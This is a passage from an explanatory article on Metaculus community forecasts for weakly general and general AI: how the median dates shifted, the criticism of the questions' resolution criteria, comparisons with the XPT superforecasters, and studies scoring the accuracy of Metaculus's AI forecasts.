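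One commenter suspected that alarmed discussion of the new papers on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI risk, had attracted forecasters who already expected AI soon. The commenter thought these newcomers might also have considered the evidence carefully. The median alone doesn't show whether newcomers caused the shift, because it doesn't separate them from earlier forecasters who revised their forecasts.

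At least one forecaster did revise their forecast because of new evidence. This person had doubted that anyone would bother to build a single system that could both handle language and play games. In May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, one network that could chat, caption images and play Atari games, and the forecaster moved from 2034 to 2026. The forecaster also admitted to deferring somewhat to the community's view. If many others did too, a shift that began with a few newcomers could have spread to forecasters who had seen no new evidence.

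The earlier rise is harder to explain. Greg Colbourn, a commenter under the April 2022 post, wondered whether forecasters had pushed the date back during 2021 because OpenAI had not announced GPT-4. In the March 2023 LessWrong thread *Metaculus predicts weak AGI in 2 years and AGI in 10*, one participant put the turning point at December 2021, before any of the releases that people usually mention. Others replied that the data were too noisy to identify a month, and that a single steep fall in early 2022 would fit about as well. Gabe M fitted a line to the forecasts from 2022 onwards and found that the predicted date was moving closer by 16 years per year, a trend that would put AGI's arrival at Halloween 2023 if it continued.

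### Are these forecasts about general AI?

Critics have objected that these medians predict when a system will meet the questions' resolution criteria, which could be quite different from when general AI arrives. Under the April 2022 post, one commenter warned that AI had almost solved the four weakly general tasks already, and that a system that passed all four would still be far from automating all human work. A year later, David Mathers similarly commented under Leong's post that neither definition requires anything transformative.

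The Turing test in the weakly general AI question is particularly loosely defined. The text does not specify how long the conversation must last, how many judges are needed or how often the system must fool them. The Loebner contest last ran in 2019, so no official competition can settle the matter either.

The limit on SAT papers has the opposite problem. A language model trained on much of the web has very likely seen more than ten, and developers rarely publish their training data. On a strict reading, a model with full marks might fail, or outsiders could not tell whether it had passed. The limit was in the text by March 2023 and may be older. In his February 2021 summary, Alexander wrote that the system must succeed "without needing excessive training data", although he could have meant the 100 hours of play.

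The game, Montezuma's Revenge, is hard to learn by trial and error because a player has to do many things right before earning any points. It's a reasonable test of learning, but an AI system that couldn't play it could still change most office work. The same is true of the model car in the general AI question, since a system that could do every remote job would not qualify if it had no robotic skills. A system that passed all four tests, however, might be unable to run a project for several months or make a scientific discovery. The criteria are stricter than most people's idea of general AI in some ways and weaker in others. A Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would decide it was, but there was very little trading.

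Better evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. One of its questions combined the game from Anthony's list with the Turing test and the tests of expert knowledge and programming from Barnett's. Hadshar judged it harder than the weakly general AI question and easier than the general AI one. Superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier tournaments, gave a median forecast of 2060 for such a system. In a survey after the tournament, they put only a 13% chance on AGI by 2070, defined as AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour fully. They evidently thought a system could pass the tests long before it could replace human labour.

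The survey answers should be read with some caution, because respondents were not rewarded for accuracy and 78 superforecasters answered the survey question, compared with 32 to 34 for the tournament question. But the gap between the two sets of answers is very large, and it supports the critics.

Who was answering also seems to have made at least as much difference to the forecasts as the wording of the questions. On the day the XPT closed, Metaculus's medians were 2028 for the easier question and 2040 for the harder one. If the XPT participants had agreed with Metaculus forecasters about AI, their median should have fallen between those dates, but it was 2060 for the superforecasters and 2046 for the experts.

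It's unclear how closely Metaculus forecasters follow each question's wording. The 12-year gap between the two medians in October 2022 suggests they paid some attention to it, since anyone forecasting a vague idea of "AGI" would presumably have given similar dates for both. But headlines and changes in mood probably affect their forecasts too.

The best argument for detailed resolution criteria is that nobody can score a forecast without them. If the question only asked when general AI would arrive, people who defined the term differently could disagree about whether it had arrived. They might also answer inconsistently. In the XPT survey, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least an even chance, yet 38% agreed that it would arise within the next 50 years, which is almost the same period.

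The XPT also asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, which left the definition to his judgement. Superforecasters gave this about a 1% chance by 2030 and 21% by 2050. This approach avoids arbitrary tests such as the model car, but forecasters have to predict one man's opinion. Exact criteria are probably better for a public forecasting site, as long as people who quote the median also say what was being forecast.

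### The forecasts since Dempsey left

From December 2024 to June 2026, the median forecast for weakly general AI moved later by about a year and a half, roughly the time that had passed. In most readings, the forecast date was about two years away; the shortest wait, on Metaculus's page in August 2025, was 20 months. The expected wait hardly changed, which is odd because AI improved a great deal over this period.

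The one remaining test may explain this. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, counted three of the four tests as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd test and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game.

His count uses three models where the question requires one, although a newer model could probably do all three language tasks. The SAT limit is harder to get around without the developer's help. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a separate market with looser rules, one trader bet against it because of the game and the single-system requirement. The Metaculus question was still open when 2026 began. Some of the remaining delay may have little to do with what AI can do, since somebody has to run the tests on one system,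 or its developers have to say it would pass.

The general AI median changed direction more sharply. According to Wiblin, it moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 a year later, a delay of more than two years. But Metaculus's page showed 4 April 2030 in February 2025, so the median had probably fallen in the first weeks of the year. From that low point, it rose by about three and a half years.

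Wiblin attributes the change of mood in 2025 to disappointment with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They became much better at mathematics and coding, but not at messier tasks such as organising an event. More than two thirds of the improvement came from giving them more time to think, and there were not enough chips to keep increasing that time at the same rate. He was not very confident in this account, because AI companies had usually found something else to scale up when one method stopped producing gains. None of his reasons relates to the criterion of assembling a model car, another hint that people were forecasting more than the literal criteria.

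Both medians moved earlier again after June 2026. By October at the latest, the median for weakly general AI had moved about ten months, to 3 September 2027, and the median for general AI more than two years, to 8 November 2030. The "key factors" listed on the question pages do little to explain such changes. For example, in October 2025, a joke about AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna had 22 votes on the page for weakly general AI.

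The latest median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* is 15 April 2030, from about 1,900 forecasters. The page links to a post of 10 November 2026, so the figure is from that day or later. The date is only 11 days later than the February 2025 median, but the expected wait has shrunk from about five years to less than three and a half. The question was still open when this median was recorded, and the weakly general AI question was unresolved when last checked, between June and October 2026.

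## Who used the AI forecasts, and how accurate they proved

The median forecasts for the two general AI questions spread well beyond Metaculus while both questions were still open. Nobody could score these forecasts yet, so anyone who relied on them had to judge them by Metaculus's record on other questions, most of which had much nearer deadlines.

### Who used the forecasts

The research group Epoch AI compared forecasts for AGI and for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and announced the comparison in *Literature review of TAI timelines* (Sevilla, 2023). Epoch's staff each judged how likely each forecaster or group, including Metaculus, was to be well calibrated on this problem, and Epoch averaged their answers into weights.

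| Forecast | Weight | Chance by 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, a team of forecasters | 0.40 | 60% | 2043 |
| Metaculus, general AI question, October 2022 | 0.23 | 63% | 2039 |
| Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher | 0.17 | 60% | 2040 |
| Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI timelines | 0.12 | 44% | 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey of 738 AI researchers | 0.08 | 40% | 2059 |

Epoch gave Metaculus a weight of 0.23, almost three times that of the survey of published AI researchers. Metaculus scores also helped Samotsvety indirectly, since that team's members had qualified through strong results on Metaculus and in forecasting contests. Epoch averaged the forecasts' odds, which gave a 57% chance by 2050. Leaving Metaculus out and scaling up the other weights would have lowered this only to about 55%, because Samotsvety and Cotra had reached similar numbers. Epoch also warned that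 the accuracy of Metaculus's long-term AI forecasts was unclear.

Some participants in the XPT, the 2022 tournament with a similar question on advanced AI, also consulted Metaculus. Hadshar reports that one team argued that Metaculus had a solid record and that it might be wise to defer to it somewhat, but that participants also argued it was too optimistic about AI. The superforecasters can't have deferred very much, since their median was at least 20 years later than either of Metaculus's medians.

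Scott Alexander both drew on the forecasts and questioned them. In *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* he gave his readers the median forecast for weakly general AI and the wide spread around it. He also described an older question on whether a program would beat a professional at the board game Go. The forecast rose from 30% to 90% after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the professional Fan Hui, which showed how much the win had surprised forecasters. Alexander doubted the forecast for world GDP in 2050, because a few people's enormous figures seemed to have pulled it far above what most forecasters expected.

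Our World in Data, a site that explains global trends to general readers, included Metaculus forecasts in a chart by Max Roser. *AI timelines* (Aldred, 2023) shared the chart. It covers 1,128 people: 812 AI experts, 315 Metaculus forecasters shown as one aggregate, and Cotra. Roser's first conclusion was that there was no consensus.

The Decoder reported the median forecast for weakly general AI under a headline about "human-like AI by 2026". It listed several of the question's tests, but presented January 2026 as the date when Metaculus expected the system, without mentioning that forecasters thought a later date equally likely. The campaign group PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most powerful AI, conveyed the uncertainty better. Its *Timelines to AGI* lists the Metaculus forecast first, as a 50% chance of weak AGI by 2027. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the careers organisation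 80,000 Hours, classed Metaculus under expert forecasters and credited it with good forecasts of near-term political and economic events.

At least one government cited the forecasts. In *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), written after consulting more than 50 experts, the UK's Government Office for Science noted that surveys from 2011 to 2022 put a 50% chance of human-level AI between 2040 and 2068. It added that forecasts on some prediction platforms put AGI much sooner, with a footnote linking to Metaculus's weakly general AI question. It did not give the question's median forecast, and elsewhere in the paper it called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" that often overestimates or underestimates technological progress.

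The UK government wrote *Frontier AI* (2023) for discussions at the 2023 AI Safety Summit and marked it as not government policy. The paper sets out no policy responses, so the footnote is not evidence that a Metaculus forecast changed a decision.

In the comments on *Metaculus predicts weak AGI in 2 years and AGI in 10*, Guy Raveh said that the forecasts were no better than a coin flip at predicting which of two periods AGI would arrive in, and that people shouldn't defer to them. Gabriel Mukobi thought the forecasts were worth following, but that people should also form their own view and then compare the two. Another critic guessed that fewer than a fifth of Metaculus's AI forecasters had done as much preparation as it takes to read one long report on AI risk, because the site encouraged shallow forecasts on many questions.

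Vasco Grilo, who had just studied Metaculus's record, told Mukobi it wasn't obvious that people should ignore the AI forecasts, and cited Epoch's weight of 0.23. That weight was only the opinion of Epoch's staff, and the forecasts' scores were better evidence.

### Dillon's study of 2021

In July 2021 Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research group Rethink Priorities, collected data on 259 AI questions. Ninety of them came from the site's separate AI section, so probably many of them opened before Dempsey took charge. Dillon used the Community Prediction from a quarter of the way through each question's life to avoid easy last-minute forecasts.

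Forty-one of the resolved questions asked whether some development would happen by a deadline. The forecasts implied that about 17 of these developments would happen, and 11 did. If the forecast probabilities had been right and the questions independent, there would have been a 2.5% chance of 11 or fewer happening. But a slow year in AI can cause many questions to resolve No together, so the true chance was higher. Dillon called this weak evidence that forecasters expected AI developments too soon.

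The problem did not show in the Brier score, which was 0.203, almost exactly what these forecasts would have averaged if perfectly calibrated.

Forecasters were overconfident on questions with a numeric answer. Only 2 of 16 answers fell inside the middle half of the forecast, when about eight should have. If the questions were independent and the forecasts well calibrated, a result that poor would occur about once in 480 tries. The errors were evenly split, with eight answers showing faster progress than forecast and eight showing slower. Both answers inside the middle half were counts of research papers, which Dillon thought forecasters could mostly get right by extending the trend.

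Seven of the 41 date questions had resolved by 2021, six of them earlier than the median forecast. This does not by itself show that forecasters had underestimated AI, because a question about an event expected in 2040 could only have resolved by 2021 if the event came early. Dillon therefore also counted the questions that were still open. Forecasters had given 11 events at least a 25% chance of happening by then, and their probabilities implied that about six or more would. Four did, though a fifth question perhaps should have been resolved as well.

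The data also had gaps because many AI questions were overdue for resolution. One question writer told Dillon that he would resolve up to 40 of his overdue questions within weeks, but 18 months later he had not done so.

### Grilo's study of 2023

In March 2023, Grilo compared Metaculus's accuracy on AI questions with its accuracy across all subjects. On the site's track record page, the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.126 over all questions and 0.237 on those in the artificial intelligence category, averaged over the time the questions were open. He described the AI score as close to random, because always answering 50% scores 0.25.

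About 36.5% of the yes-or-no AI questions in his data resolved Yes, and a person who answered 36.5% every time would have scored 0.365 × 0.635 = 0.232, slightly better than the crowd. Nobody could have known that share in advance, but 0.25 is an easy score to beat when most questions resolve No. The Metaculus Prediction did much better, at 0.168.

In his reply under *Metaculus predicts weak AGI in 2 years and AGI in 10*, Grilo also gave scores grouped by how far ahead the forecasts were made.

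| Time before resolution | AI questions | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 |

On AI questions, the Community Prediction a year ahead was slightly worse than always predicting 50%. Across all subjects, it did better at that range, scoring 0.145. The AI result is the best support for Raveh's complaint, but it rests on only 13 questions, so a single confident miss could have raised the average by almost 0.08. The Metaculus Prediction scored best a year ahead, but this is surely an accident of which questions stayed open that long, since it would be odd if AI were easier to forecast from further away.

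### Metaculus's reply

Metaculus (2023) published its reply on 30 May. Its staff had scored every resolved question in any of four AI categories, and argued that the figure of 0.237 came from only a small subset. The wider set had 64 binary questions, with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users, and 88 continuous questions, with 13,683 forecasts from 1,114 users. Metaculus reported these averages, where lower is better:

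| | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, 64 binary questions | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.25 (always 50%) |
| CRPS, 88 continuous questions | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.172 (flat forecast) |

The main argument was that a score of 0.207 can come from excellent forecasting. When a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives an event a probability p, their expected Brier score is

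p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

A perfectly calibrated forecaster whose questions all had probabilities near 29% or 71% would have an expected Brier score of about 0.206 (0.29 × 0.71), about the same as the Metaculus crowd's score.

Metaculus then simulated random outcomes for the 64 questions many times, assuming that the average Community Prediction on each was exactly right. Nearly a quarter of the simulated scores were worse than 0.207, so the data were consistent with perfect calibration. Metaculus concluded that nobody could call the forecasts near chance.

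The first half of that conclusion is sound, but the second doesn't follow from it. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell one question from another, for example by giving 36.5% to every question in a set where 36.5% resolve Yes. To show that the crowd knew more than the overall share of Yes answers, Metaculus needed to compare the crowd's score of 0.207 with the score from forecasting that share on all 64 questions, but it didn't report the share. Its comparison with random guessing is even less helpful, because no sensible person forecasts that way.

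The evidence of accuracy is stronger for continuous questions. The Community Prediction's CRPS on these was 44% below that of the flat forecast, compared with a 17% improvement over the baseline on binary questions. Metaculus resampled the questions and estimated a less than 0.1% chance that luck could explain the result. But a flat forecast is a weak baseline because it doesn't use the current value or the recent trend, which a forecaster would look up first.

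The Metaculus Prediction, the more sophisticated aggregate, was clearly better than the Community Prediction on yes-or-no questions but worse on continuous questions about AI, which covered dates and numbers. A Metaculus researcher said in the comments that the gap on continuous questions also appeared in the log score. The crowd had been overconfident on the AI questions it got most wrong, and extremising made this worse, which fits Dillon's finding on numeric questions.

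Because Metaculus was judging its own product, a commenter pointed out a conflict of interest and asked for the data and analysis so that others could reproduce them. The commenter did not suggest that there was any mistake. The researcher referred the commenter to Metaculus's public data interface and offered to share the code, which was mixed in with a larger project.

### From short questions to distant dates

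The most quoted forecasts could not yet be tested. Metaculus gave the general AI question as an example of its most meaningful continuous questions, but that question was still open, so it was not among the 88 that produced the CRPS of 0.096. Dillon's yes-or-no questions all ran for less than a year, with a median of 77 days. Grilo found only one AI question on which forecasts made three years before the answer could be scored.

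Metaculus acknowledged that a good record across its AI categories, which included company funding, export bans and the popularity of research fields, didn't guarantee accuracy on any particular question. A forecaster who predicts next year's paper counts very well might still be unable to predict when a machine will pass a two-hour Turing test.

The XPT offered a more direct check on whether short-run skill carries over to long-run questions. The organisers scored 38 of its 172 questions and compared people's accuracy with their views on long-term dangers (Forecasting Research Institute, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*). The correlations were all close to zero, so accurate forecasters were about as worried about the century ahead as inaccurate ones. This doesn't show who is right about the long run, but it means that picking the best short-run forecasters would not have settled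 the argument.

The same results suggest that a fair baseline would be hard to beat. Individual XPT forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate, but even it showed no sign of beating the trend rule.

### Too early or too late?

Dillon found weak signs that forecasters expected AI developments sooner than they happened, but Prieto later found that they had underestimated progress on benchmarks. More recent evidence mostly supports Prieto's finding, although it comes from other groups of forecasters.

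AI did far better on three language and mathematics benchmarks than participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had expected, and in July 2025 it reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given these four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad result alone, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, both groups overestimated progress in two other technologies, expecting green hydrogen to become cheaper and carbon capture to grow faster than they did.

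A group that expected AI to advance quickly was much better at forecasting benchmark results. About 420 people took a survey by the AI Digest, a publication that explains AI progress, on where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI found that the group's median forecasts were nearly exact on two of five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On a test of machine learning research, the forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. The forecasts were too low on two other benchmarks and slightly too high on the fifth.

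The forecasters were less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had supplied an outdated starting figure, though Epoch thought this explained only part of the gap. The forecasters also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. Here too, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate in their short-run forecasts as those who expected them later.

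By October 2026, forecasting errors had grown. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better, and those who were too optimistic were mostly the heads of AI companies, who overestimated progress slightly. In August 2025, Todd had forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most forecasts from the same panel. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

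AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those in September 2026. Todd had predicted a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. He and most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment.

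Epoch, Todd and the XPT's organisers did not score the Metaculus crowd. The crowd compares well with the XPT superforecasters in one respect, because its AGI dates were decades earlier and the superforecasters went on to underestimate AI badly. But its date for weakly general AI was too early. In spring 2023 it forecast January 2026, which passed with the question still open, even as AI was beating most forecasts in mathematics. One miss is little evidence of how well calibrated the crowd was, and it may have more to do with the Atari game in the question's criteria than with what AI could do.
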